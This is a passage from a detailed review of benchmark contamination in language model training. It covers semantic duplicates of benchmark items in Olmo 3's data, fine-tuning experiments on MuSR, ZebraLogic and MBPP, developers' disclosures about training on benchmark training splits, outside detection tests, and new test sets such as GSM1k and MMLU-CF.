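- CodeForces, harder problems from programming competitions.
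- MuSR, from which they used 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each.
- ZebraLogic, 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues.

For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, the researchers used an embedding search to find the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then checked 100 of these for semantic duplicates, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the pairs Flash flagged. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers found no texts similar to the MuSR mysteries.

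They then tested how many of the confirmed pairs the usual filters would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (50 shared characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's (13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

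The last row also includes two methods made for computer code, each of which removed about 0.2% of the MBPP pairs.

Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, which probably removed many of the copies that overlap filters can find. Most of what remained had escaped one filter, so other filters of the same type were bound to do badly on it. Their poor results therefore don't show that filters catch hardly anything.

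Only a minority of the duplicates were rewordings. The researchers sorted 2,350 of them by type. Near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations (including into another programming language) made up about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The largest group, 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP, was different problems that the same algorithm solves.

Many of these matches look like ordinary teaching material. One MBPP problem is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its match is a one-line function in another language that contains the formula. Another is to find how far the zeros can outnumber the ones in any stretch of a binary string. The matching text is about finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, and a standard textbook method solves both. A programming course would cover much of this, so the 100% figure partly reflects how elementary MBPP is.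 Deleting every such text would remove much of what a model needs to learn programming.

### How reliable was the judge?

Spiesberger and colleagues compared the first judge's verdicts with their own hand labels for 190 pairs. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the training problem was more general than the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. The researchers regard their totals as lower bounds because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly flagged, and because they checked only a small part of the data.

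That is convincing for MBPP. About 40% of the candidates sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates, far more than false alarms could produce.

The CodeForces total is less certain. The judge checked up to 234,000 pairs (468 problems, each with 100 candidates from each of five datasets), and 1,150 were confirmed as duplicates. A false-alarm rate of about 0.5% would produce just as many, and a sample of 190 pairs is too small to rule out that rate. Many of the confirmed pairs must be real, since the review by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed most false alarms and 15% of the pairs were nearly word for word. But the true share of CodeForces problems with a duplicate in the searched data could be somewhat below 76%.

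### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

Finding duplicates doesn't establish that they raise scores. To find out whether they do, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, wrote the worked answers for training.

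The researchers made the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR, they generated new stories from the logical outline behind each mystery, and in some versions also changed details that don't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP, they used alternative solutions in the same programming language.

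Each benchmark also had a control, a different test meant to require similar skills. For comparison, the researchers trained some models on near neighbours, the non-duplicate texts from Olmo 3's data that the embedding search ranked closest to the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent. Models trained on no duplicates have only one score for the benchmark.

| Benchmark (control) | Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
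|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| | Near neighbours | – | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 49.3 to 50.7 |
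| | Near neighbours | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Near neighbours | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The MuSR results show the pattern of shallow generalization. The gain was about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, and it was much the same for exact copies as for new stories with the same logic. The control stayed flat, and near neighbours had almost no effect.

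The other two benchmarks fit it less well. On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 on the other. Training on semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Olmo 3 had also trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic before the experiment, so many of the puzzles in the half not copied in the experiment were already in its training data.

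Training on semantic duplicates of half of MBPP raised accuracy by 8.7 points on that half and 7.2 on the other. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain could be chance. Accuracy on HumanEval, the control, rose by 11.7 points, more than on either half of MBPP. If that gain is real, the model became better at programming in general, which is the opposite of shallow generalization.

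### A more realistic amount

A developer would not normally fine-tune a model only on duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common they are. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts overall.

They applied this rate to MuSR. The clean training set had 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. In the contaminated set, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates of 125 mysteries, half of the total, with four duplicates for each. A third set had 500 exact copies instead. They trained three base models on each set. The table gives accuracy in percent, after ten passes through the training data, on the half of MuSR that had no duplicates in training.

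| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points more than fine-tuning on clean data, and the difference was statistically significant for all three models. An apparent earlier draft of the paper, *soft contamination*, gives a gain of 13 to 19 points. That range roughly matches the gain over the models before any fine-tuning, and clean data also produced part of that gain.

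The size of the effect depended on the model and the length of training. After five passes, Olmo 3 had gained nothing from the duplicates. The version trained with duplicates later led the version trained on clean data by 11 points, partly because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Compared with the clean version's score after five passes, the lead is only 5 points. For Qwen3.5, the lead was already 12.6 points after five passes.

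The rate of 4 in 10,000 is also realistic only for MBPP. Simple programming tasks are very common in training data, but the researchers found no mysteries like MuSR's in Olmo 3's data. That rate is also for a single mystery. With 125 of them, one training example in 20 was a MuSR-style mystery, and the model was trained on each example ten times, which amounts to substantial practice.

### Is duplication the cause?

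In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR results, the half of the benchmark without duplicates improved just as much as the duplicated half. This suggests that training on other mysteries of the same kind was enough to improve a model's performance on a mystery, even without a duplicate of it. Spiesberger and colleagues instead attribute the gains to duplication rather than similarity, because near neighbours didn't help.

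The near neighbours do not contradict this, because they were not mysteries of the same kind. The closest had a cosine similarity to MuSR of only about 0.4. A better comparison would train on new mysteries from the program that generated MuSR, each with its own logical outline. If those also raised scores by 20 points, the gain would not depend on duplication.

Each story gives evidence about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, along with suspicious facts that don't affect the solution. A model could plausibly learn to check the first three and ignore the rest, which should help it across all 250 mysteries. It would gain much less on TrueDetective, whose mysteries don't come from the same program. The base models also started close to 50%, the expected score from guessing between two suspects, much as many older models started close to 25% on MMLU.

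The worked answers may also explain some of the gain. Olmo 3 reached about 87% on the mysteries after training on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of them, and about 82% after training on answers from GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%. So part of the gain depended on how well the model that wrote the answers reasoned. If the near neighbours kept their original answers, the models trained on them did not learn from this reasoning, which would make the comparison unfair.

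The flat controls are weak evidence that the gain was narrow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing yields about 24%, so the test might be too hard for the model to show a moderate improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice with logic puzzles to help with those. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

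Their experiments show that training on questions like a benchmark's can raise scores on its other questions by 10 to 20 points, but they don't show that the training questions have to be duplicates, or how much of the progress on any published benchmark comes from such training.

### Do filters still catch the worst cases?

Simple filters arguably remove the copies that raise scores the most, and the experiment with 10,000 examples supports this. On the duplicated half of MuSR, the two Qwen models scored 99% and 100% after training on exact copies, about 38 points higher than after clean training. Training on semantic duplicates raised their scores by only 13 to 15 points over clean training.

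A search of web text also suggests that exact copies are common. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338. Their method, which also accepts words with similar meanings and small insertions or deletions, flagged another 36. They read all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches, 18 with nearly the same text and 11 with different numbers.

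One of their examples is an MMLU question that asks the reader to complete a sentence about the difference between direct and alternating current. A web page contained almost the same sentence, including the ending, which says that charges in direct current flow "in one direction".

The comparison favors exact matching, however, because Yoneda and colleagues did not inspect the 338 exact matches in the same way, and some may be harmless. Their looser search also works word by word, and they note that it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It would miss most of the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues produced, and all of the cases Spiesberger and colleagues found in which different problems share an algorithm.

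Developers who filter their training data can also leave in exact copies of benchmark questions, which filters are best at catching. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, although the developers reported ZebraLogic scores and had a decontamination process. Their filter may have missed the copies, or it may never have run on that data. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, probably at least partly because of the copies. The developers have since corrected the error.

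Overlap filters are worth running because they take little compute and remove the examples from which a model can most easily memorise answers. But finding few matches with an n-gram filter is evidence only that the data contains few close copies of test questions.

### When there is nothing to find

Suppose that an overlap check worked perfectly and found a match for a share f of a benchmark's questions. The gain from training would still have two parts:

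total gain = f × (gain on matched questions) + (1 − f) × (gain on the other questions)

Only the first part concerns overlap. When Olmo 3 trained on exact copies of half of MuSR (f = 0.5), its score rose 21.9 points on the copied questions and 21.3 on the others, or 21.6 overall.

This exposes a weakness in a common follow-up test, in which developers drop the matched questions and score the model again, as the IronLLM team did. For Olmo 3 on MuSR, that would lower the score from 87.6% to 87.3%. Developers could easily conclude that the copies had made no difference, although the score on the remaining questions was still 21 points higher than before training.

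The follow-up test works better when the model has memorised answers. Qwen3 scored 99.2% on the copied half and 65.6% on the other, so dropping the copied questions would lower its score by about 17 points. Its score would still be almost 7 points above that of the model trained on clean data.

For MMLU's auxiliary split, f is probably close to zero, and nearly all of the gain is in the second part of the formula. If a model was trained on the split, reporting "no overlap" beside its score would be truthful, but it would not make the score comparable with that of a model that had no practice with the format.

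### Could a benchmark resist contamination?

A benchmark's creators could try to publish the test questions in a form that is useless for training, instead of searching training data for them. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) propose this in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. They would release a model's internal representation of each question instead of the question's text.

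The idea relies on a difference between using and training a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. As a Transformer processes a prompt, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token in every layer. It can then write its answer using these stored vectors, known as the KV cache, without going back to the text. Ordinary training requires the text because it compares the model's predictions with the actual tokens.

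The creators would run each question through a chosen model and publish the resulting cache, along with one vector from the end of the prompt and the correct answer in plain text. To test a different model, an evaluator would first have to translate the cache into that model's internal format. Al-Lawati and colleagues think this is feasible because other researchers have joined layers from two separately trained networks with little loss of performance.

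The proposal comes from a position paper, without a trial, and it faces practical problems. The cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 GB for Llama 2 7B, although compression could reduce this to 350 MB by the paper's estimate. If an MMLU question averages 100 tokens, the compressed test would take about 5 GB, compared with a few megabytes for the text. The method doesn't work for models with other designs, and errors in translation could make a model look worse than it is. Outsiders also couldn't read the questions to check their quality.

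Keeping the text secret may be harder still. Researchers have already reconstructed text from KV caches. Al-Lawati and colleagues reply that this works much less well on newer kinds of Transformer, and suggest adding noise or disguising the cache. If the cache lets a model answer the question, a simpler attack may be to add an instruction to repeat it. Heavy compression might blur the exact wording, but Yang and colleagues showed that training on paraphrased questions is enough to push a small model's MMLU score above 80%.

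Much of the problem would remain even if a benchmark were perfectly secret. Most of the duplicates in Olmo 3's data are common exercises that people could have written without seeing MBPP or CodeForces, so hiding those benchmarks would not remove them. Developers would also still know the format, because the proposal includes publishing some sample questions as text. Training a model on MMLU's auxiliary split could raise its score on a hidden MMLU for the same reason that it raises its score on the public one.

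## Do developers train on benchmark training splits, and can outsiders tell?

Some developers openly train on benchmarks' training splits, while others exclude them. Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to test the model itself. These tests can often detect that a model has memorised a training split word for word, but they are much worse at detecting the kind of practice that MMLU's auxiliary split provides. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a benchmark's training split.

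### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI disclosed in an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had mixed questions from the training splits of GSM8K and MATH into GPT-4's training data to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. These questions made up a tiny fraction of the training data, and OpenAI left some of the questions in the splits out. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI recommended treating the GSM8K result as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning".

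In *Gemini* (2023), Google reported giving two models a hundred extra fine-tuning steps on extracts from the websites behind HellaSwag's training split. The models' pretraining data had not included these extracts. With one solved example in the prompt, the larger model, Gemini Ultra, then scored 96.0% on the validation questions, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. Google left the extra steps out of its main results, in which Ultra scored 87.8% with ten examples in the prompt, compared with the 95.3% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. The two comparisons use different prompts, but the extra steps seem to have been enough to move Ultra ahead of GPT-4.

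Meta tried including the GSM8K and MATH training splits in annealing, the last stage of pretraining, during which the learning rate falls to zero. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this improved the 8-billion-parameter model's validation results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but hardly helped the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta then kept the training splits of common benchmarks out of the real annealing data to measure the model's "true few-shot learning capabilities". Benchmarks still influenced training through the choice of data mixtures described earlier.

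Several developers of smaller or open models have also disclosed such training. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists GLM-130B, Qwen, Nemotron-4 15B, InternLM-2 and MiniCPM as models whose developers explicitly put supervised data (tasks with their answers) into pretraining.

### A stricter practice

Google's Flan collection is the best-known case of developers keeping a benchmark out of their training data. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) uses MMLU as a held-out test, and Flan's developers also removed the 44 related tasks mentioned earlier.

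Even so, the Flan collection contains a lot of training data that prepares a model for MMLU. Longpre and colleagues count all 46 UnifiedQA tasks as part of it, including RACE, the source of most of the auxiliary split. A model fine-tuned on Flan has therefore been trained on much the same reading exams as one fine-tuned on the auxiliary split, although its developers can truthfully call MMLU held out.

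The choice of fine-tuning data had a large effect on this held-out score. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on four collections and tested it on MMLU with solved examples in the prompt. It scored 31.1% after one collection and 52.4% after Flan. Some of that difference may be real ability, since Flan covers far more tasks than most of the others. But removing only Flan's training prompts with solved examples lowered the score from 52.4% to 38.7%. The same change lowered the score by only 3 points when the test prompt had no examples, so the model had mostly lost practice with one prompt layout.

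### Is it legitimate?

Those who defend the practice argue that a training split exists to be trained on. Even researchers who study contamination often assume this. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), the researchers made their "clean" model by fine-tuning on 660 of GSM8K's training questions mixed with 1,840 general instructions, then trained it further on 660 test questions to make the contaminated model. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) likewise describe fine-tuning on the official training splits as free of contamination.

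The opposing view is that a developer should not present a score as few-shot if it depends on thousands of training examples. This was Meta's reason for leaving the splits out, and Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument about MMLU. "Few-shot" means that the model learned the task from a handful of examples in the prompt. That isn't true if the model has already trained on 7,500 problems by the same writers, even if the prompt contains only five.

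The objection is mainly to the label, so an accurate label resolves most of it. In Google's comparison table, the entry for GPT-4 on GSM8K reads "SFT & 5-shot CoT", where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and CoT for written-out reasoning. That describes what OpenAI did only loosely, but it lets readers see that the 92.0% is a different kind of result from the 80.0% beside it for Google's older PaLM 2, which has no such note. A score after training on MMLU's auxiliary split can be labeled a transfer result, a term MMLU's creators provided.

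Similarly, Xu and colleagues consider it acceptable to use benchmark data to improve a model, but object when developers don't document it. They propose that every release include a "Benchmark Transparency Card" stating whether the developers trained on any split of a common benchmark, whether they rewrote or expanded the questions, and how they ran the tests.

### What disclosure settles

Disclosure lets readers see whether two models had similar preparation, but not how many points the preparation added. OpenAI gave no GSM8K score for a GPT-4 trained without the two splits. Readers also can't correct for the preparation using another model's gain, because the same data clearly helped Meta's 8-billion-parameter model but did almost nothing for its largest one.

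A disclosure can also cover less than it seems to. OpenAI masked HellaSwag's validation questions out of GPT-4's training, but GPT-4 could still have trained on HellaSwag's training questions or on the web pages behind them. Google's experiment suggests that those pages alone can add several points. Meta's statement about Llama 3 covers only the annealing data.

Developers can also disclose only what they know. The developers of Aquila2, a family of Chinese models, discovered they had accidentally trained on GSM8K and said so in their documentation. Olmo 3's developers missed the ZebraLogic puzzles in their own data. Such admissions also give outsiders models with a known training history on which to test detection methods.

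### Comparing a model's familiarity with two splits

Xu and colleagues designed their test for people who can run a model but can't see its training data. A model that has trained on a text usually predicts it better than a similar text it has never seen. They measure this in two ways. The first is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better prediction. For the second measure, n-gram accuracy, the researchers cut off a question and its solution at five random points and count how often the model continues with exactly the right next five (or ten) tokens.

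Comparing these figures directly between training and test questions would be risky, since one split might simply be easier to predict. The researchers therefore compare each split with reworded versions of itself:

1. ChatGPT rewrites every question three times, keeping the structure and changing the wording.
2. The researchers measure the model's n-gram accuracy on the original questions and average it over the rewritten ones.
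3. They calculate the percentage drop from the original to the rewritten version, separately for each split.
4. They subtract the drop on the test split from the drop on the training split.

In the researchers' example, a model predicts 38.47% of 5-grams correctly on the original training questions and 21.52% on the rewritten ones, a relative drop of (38.47 − 21.52) ÷ 38.47, or 44.06%. If the drop on the test split were only 10%, the difference between the two drops would be about 34 points, a strong sign that the model had trained on the training split in its original wording. For perplexity, they reverse the subtraction because lower values are better.

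They first checked the method on Mistral 7B, an open model, by training it on 1,000 benchmark questions and keeping another 1,000 unseen. Before training, the drop was essentially the same on both sets. Afterwards, it was clearly larger on the trained questions. It also grew somewhat on the unseen ones, so training on one part of a benchmark makes the wording of the rest more familiar.

Xu and colleagues then tested 31 models. The table shows the percentage-point difference between the training and test splits of GSM8K for some of them.

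| Model | By perplexity | By n-gram accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-7B | 75.3 | 23.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 67.8 | 29.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Base | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 10.3 | 22.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.9 | −2.1 |

The two InternLM2 rows are the most convincing. The Base model is the version from before its developers continued pretraining on science and mathematics data. Based on the InternLM2 technical report, Xu and colleagues suspected that this data included GSM8K's training split. The difference rises from close to zero before that stage to very large after it. Aquila2's high figure agrees with its documentation, and Llama 3's low figure agrees with Meta's account of its annealing data. Xu and colleagues conclude that about half of the 31 models may have been trained on the training splits of GSM8K or MATH.

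### Why a difference near zero is ambiguous

Suppose rewording lowers one model's accuracy by 5% on both splits, and another's by 45% on both. The difference between the splits is zero for both models, even though the first has probably seen neither split and the second has probably memorised both. The comparison therefore works worst in the most serious case, when the test questions have leaked along with the training questions.

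Xu and colleagues also suggest looking at the drops themselves, since a 45% drop on both splits is suspicious even if the difference between them is not. They further suggest looking for individual questions on which the model predicts every sampled 5-gram correctly. Qwen-1.8B did this for 223 of GSM8K's training questions and 67 of MATH's. It did the same for 25 of MATH's test questions, so some of those were probably in its training data too.

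A large positive difference does not rule out training on the test split either. Aquila2-34B had accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, but its difference was still 39.8 points by perplexity. From that figure alone, an outsider would have suspected only that the model had trained on the training split.

Reformatted data is harder to recognise. GSM8K's solutions mark the final answer with "####", but Aquila2-34B kept predicting "The answer is" at that point, presumably because its training copy used those words. It therefore failed the exact 5-gram check on text it had certainly seen. Rewording the questions before training could weaken the whole method, since the original wording would then be no more familiar to the model than ChatGPT's wording.

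### The MMLU authors' own test

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorised MMLU. They reasoned that the model would assign unusually high probability to the text of a question it had memorised, and would tend to answer it correctly. If memorisation had inflated the scores, accuracy should be highest where the questions were most probable.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, compares the average log probability of the questions in each of the 57 subjects, without their answers, with GPT-3's accuracy. The correlation was −0.43 without solved examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. GPT-3 tended to do worse in subjects with more predictable questions, which is the opposite of what memorisation should produce. The paper concludes that GPT-3 had not memorised the exact questions. It also notes that most of them came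 from PDFs or websites that put the answers on separate pages.

This is reasonable evidence against a massive leak, but a small one could easily go undetected. Each subject contributes only one point to the correlation, so ten memorised questions in a subject with several hundred would barely change it. Subjects also differ in other ways, such as how repetitive their wording is. Repetitive wording makes questions easier to predict but not easier to answer, which could produce a negative correlation strong enough to hide some memorisation.

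The test can't detect training on the auxiliary split at all. That split contains few if any of the test questions, so training on it gives a model no particular reason to find their text more probable. What rises is accuracy, and if it rises by the same amount c in every subject, the correlation stays exactly the same:

correlation(log probability, accuracy + c) = correlation(log probability, accuracy)

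In practice, the gain would vary between subjects and shift the correlation a little, but nobody could tell the cause from the shift alone. A model could gain 10 points from training on the split and still pass the test that GPT-3 passed.

### How far can such tests be trusted?

Kocyigit and Yildirim showed that leaked test data can stop affecting a model's score, then affect it again after further training. They continued pretraining four small models on 25 billion tokens, with and without five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets inserted near the beginning. The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, but by the end of pretraining they were about the same as the clean models' scores. They then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training splits, using either ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In nearly every case, the contaminated models again scored higher,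 by 2 to 4 points.

For a single model, that lead could be chance, because the standard error of a difference between two scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions is just under 2 points. The researchers also don't account for variation between training runs. But the lead reappeared in almost every model they tested, on both mathematics and programming, which is better evidence. Someone who checks for inflated scores right after pretraining may therefore miss a leak. Fine-tuning on a clean training split can also bring back the benefit of leaked test questions, so some of the gain may come from the leak rather than the split.

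Later training can also hide the traces of contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* and found that most became less effective after further reinforcement learning, although the scores remained inflated.

Tests can also raise false alarms. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) applied two methods to the same 513 MMLU questions. The first, a web search, flagged a question if the results contained at least 30% of its 8-grams and the full text of its right answer. It flagged 13.8% of the questions. The second, a guessing test, hides either a wrong option or the longest word in the question and asks the model to fill the gap. It flagged an average of 72.5% across six models.

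The second figure is almost certainly too high, because many of the gaps are easy to fill without having seen the question. Most biology students could complete "How many ___ do all human somatic cells contain?" In the algebra questions described earlier, anyone who sees "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False" can work out the fourth option. DeepSeek-R1's results also look faulty. The model never restored a hidden word or option exactly, and it answered only 29% of a set of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, which is barely better than guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual form of memorisation, but it seems more likely that a program misread the model's answers. They also estimate that leaks add about 4 points to MMLU scores, but they calculated this by multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, without measuring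 the effect directly.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a more careful example, using a method called CoDeC. The method adds other examples from the same dataset to the prompt. This normally helps a model predict a question's text, so CoDeC treats worse prediction as a sign of memorisation. Across four small models, it flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K's questions. It flagged none on a version of GSM8K with the same wording but redefined arithmetic operators. The researchers conclude that the models must have memorised the original.

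That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is not quite fair. Solved examples in the prompt are much more useful when a question uses new rules of arithmetic, because they show the model how the rules work. Prediction should then improve with or without memorisation. A positive result on GSM8K also would not by itself show which split a model had trained on, and the dispute over legitimacy depends on that.

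### A public index of web text

Outsiders can also search the public text collections that many developers use. For each collection, Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists the percentage of each benchmark's entries that it classes as "dirty" because it found matching text there. The table shows some results, including those for two sources of the auxiliary split. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages.

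| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-Baseline | Six Common Crawl releases from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 28.4% | 9.0% to 13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.5% | 16.2% | 5.4% to 7.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.8% | 34.1% | 3.1% to 11.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8% | 15.6% | 12.2% to 30.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% to 74.2% |

The system searches for exact runs of text, and for question-answering benchmarks it searches for the question but not the answer. A match therefore means that the question's wording is on the web, but not that a model could have learned the answer there, since the page may be a practice exam with no answer key. The system does not detect paraphrases or translations.

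By the leakage formula, a model that starts at 43% on MMLU could gain up to 16 points if it memorised the answers to 28.4% of the questions. The matches in DCLM-Baseline probably have a far smaller effect. When researchers on the DataComp-LM project, which produced that dataset, deleted the MMLU questions they could find in their data and retrained the model, its score did not fall.

The share of GSM8K questions with a match was 0.7% in one crawl release and 74.2% in the next one listed, perhaps because the later crawl picked up a copy of most of the dataset. A developer who used the later release without filtering it could have trained on most of the benchmark by accident. But an outsider can't learn from the index which releases a developer used or what the developer removed. OpenAI's overlap check matched about 0.6% of a sample of MMLU questions with GPT-4's pretraining data, far below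 any of the table's figures for MMLU.

### Could an outsider detect the auxiliary split?

Xu and colleagues' method cannot be applied directly to MMLU, because it needs training and test questions from the same source. An outsider could instead apply it to RACE, the auxiliary split's main source, which has its own test questions. If rewording the questions worsens a model's predictions much more on RACE's training set than on its test set, the model probably trained on the training set.

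A positive result would not identify the auxiliary split as the source, since Flan also contains RACE. That matters little for judging an MMLU score, because the model would have had similar practice either way. A negative result would be less informative. One pass through the split raised older models' MMLU scores by almost 9 points, but it may only slightly improve how well a model predicts the text. A developer could also train on newly written four-option questions on any subject. The model would get the same practice with lettered answers, and outsiders would have no published training split on which to test its memory.

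## How can a gain in ability be told from a gain on one benchmark?

Even when outsiders can't learn what data a developer used, they can test how far a gain extends. If training has taught a model medicine, it should do better on new medical questions, on questions without lettered options and on other medical exams. A gain on all of these is good evidence of wider ability. Researchers have tried to separate such gains from narrower ones by writing new questions, altering the old ones and giving every model the same preparation. No single method rules out every other explanation, but together they can narrow the possibilities.

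### New questions in the old format

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a carefully made new version of the popular test GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed about the same number of steps. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and the final test contains 1,205.

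A new test that is harder than the old one will lower scores even if nobody has cheated, so the team checked whether GSM1k was harder than GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a set of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K scored about the same on both tests.

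Some newer models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. With over 1,200 questions in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a small drop for one model could be due to chance. Consistent drops within a model family are more convincing. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model, whatever its size, did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time did about equally well on both tests.

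A model whose score drops on new problems may still be able to do the mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

Memorised test questions probably explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their published training data included a few GSM8K problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit a benchmark by collecting similar training data, or by using benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release.

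GSM1k can't detect every benefit of similar training data, because its problems are so much like GSM8K's that training on one set should help with the other. If a model scores equally well on both, memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of its GSM8K score, but it may still have been trained on thousands of similar problems.

Tests are also hard to keep private. To evaluate commercial models, the team had to send its questions to the developers' servers. It held back some extra problems in case the others leaked, and promised to publish the whole set by June 2025.

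### A private version of MMLU

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-CF*, built a much larger replacement for MMLU. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public web pages and removed duplicates and badly formatted items. They sampled 50,000 of the rest, using difficulty ratings from GPT-4o. Three language models then checked the questions for quality and safety. The final 20,000 are divided equally between a public validation set and a private test set.

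Since the questions came from the web, models might already have seen them. The team had GPT-4o reword each question, then shuffled the options. In about half of the questions, it also replaced one option with "None of the other choices". If the replaced option was correct, the new one became the correct answer.

Models scored far lower on the private split than on MMLU. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 50 models listed, scored 92.3% on MMLU and 80.3% on MMLU-CF. GPT-4o scored 88.0% and 73.4%. Contamination does not explain the whole difference, as the team's breakdown shows. The table gives accuracy in percent as the team applied each change in turn to both benchmarks.

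| Questions | GPT-4o, MMLU | GPT-4o, MMLU-CF | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.0 | 79.8 | 68.1 | 63.8 |
| Reworded | 86.1 | 78.6 | 66.3 | 62.3 |
| Reworded and shuffled | 85.0 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 61.8 |
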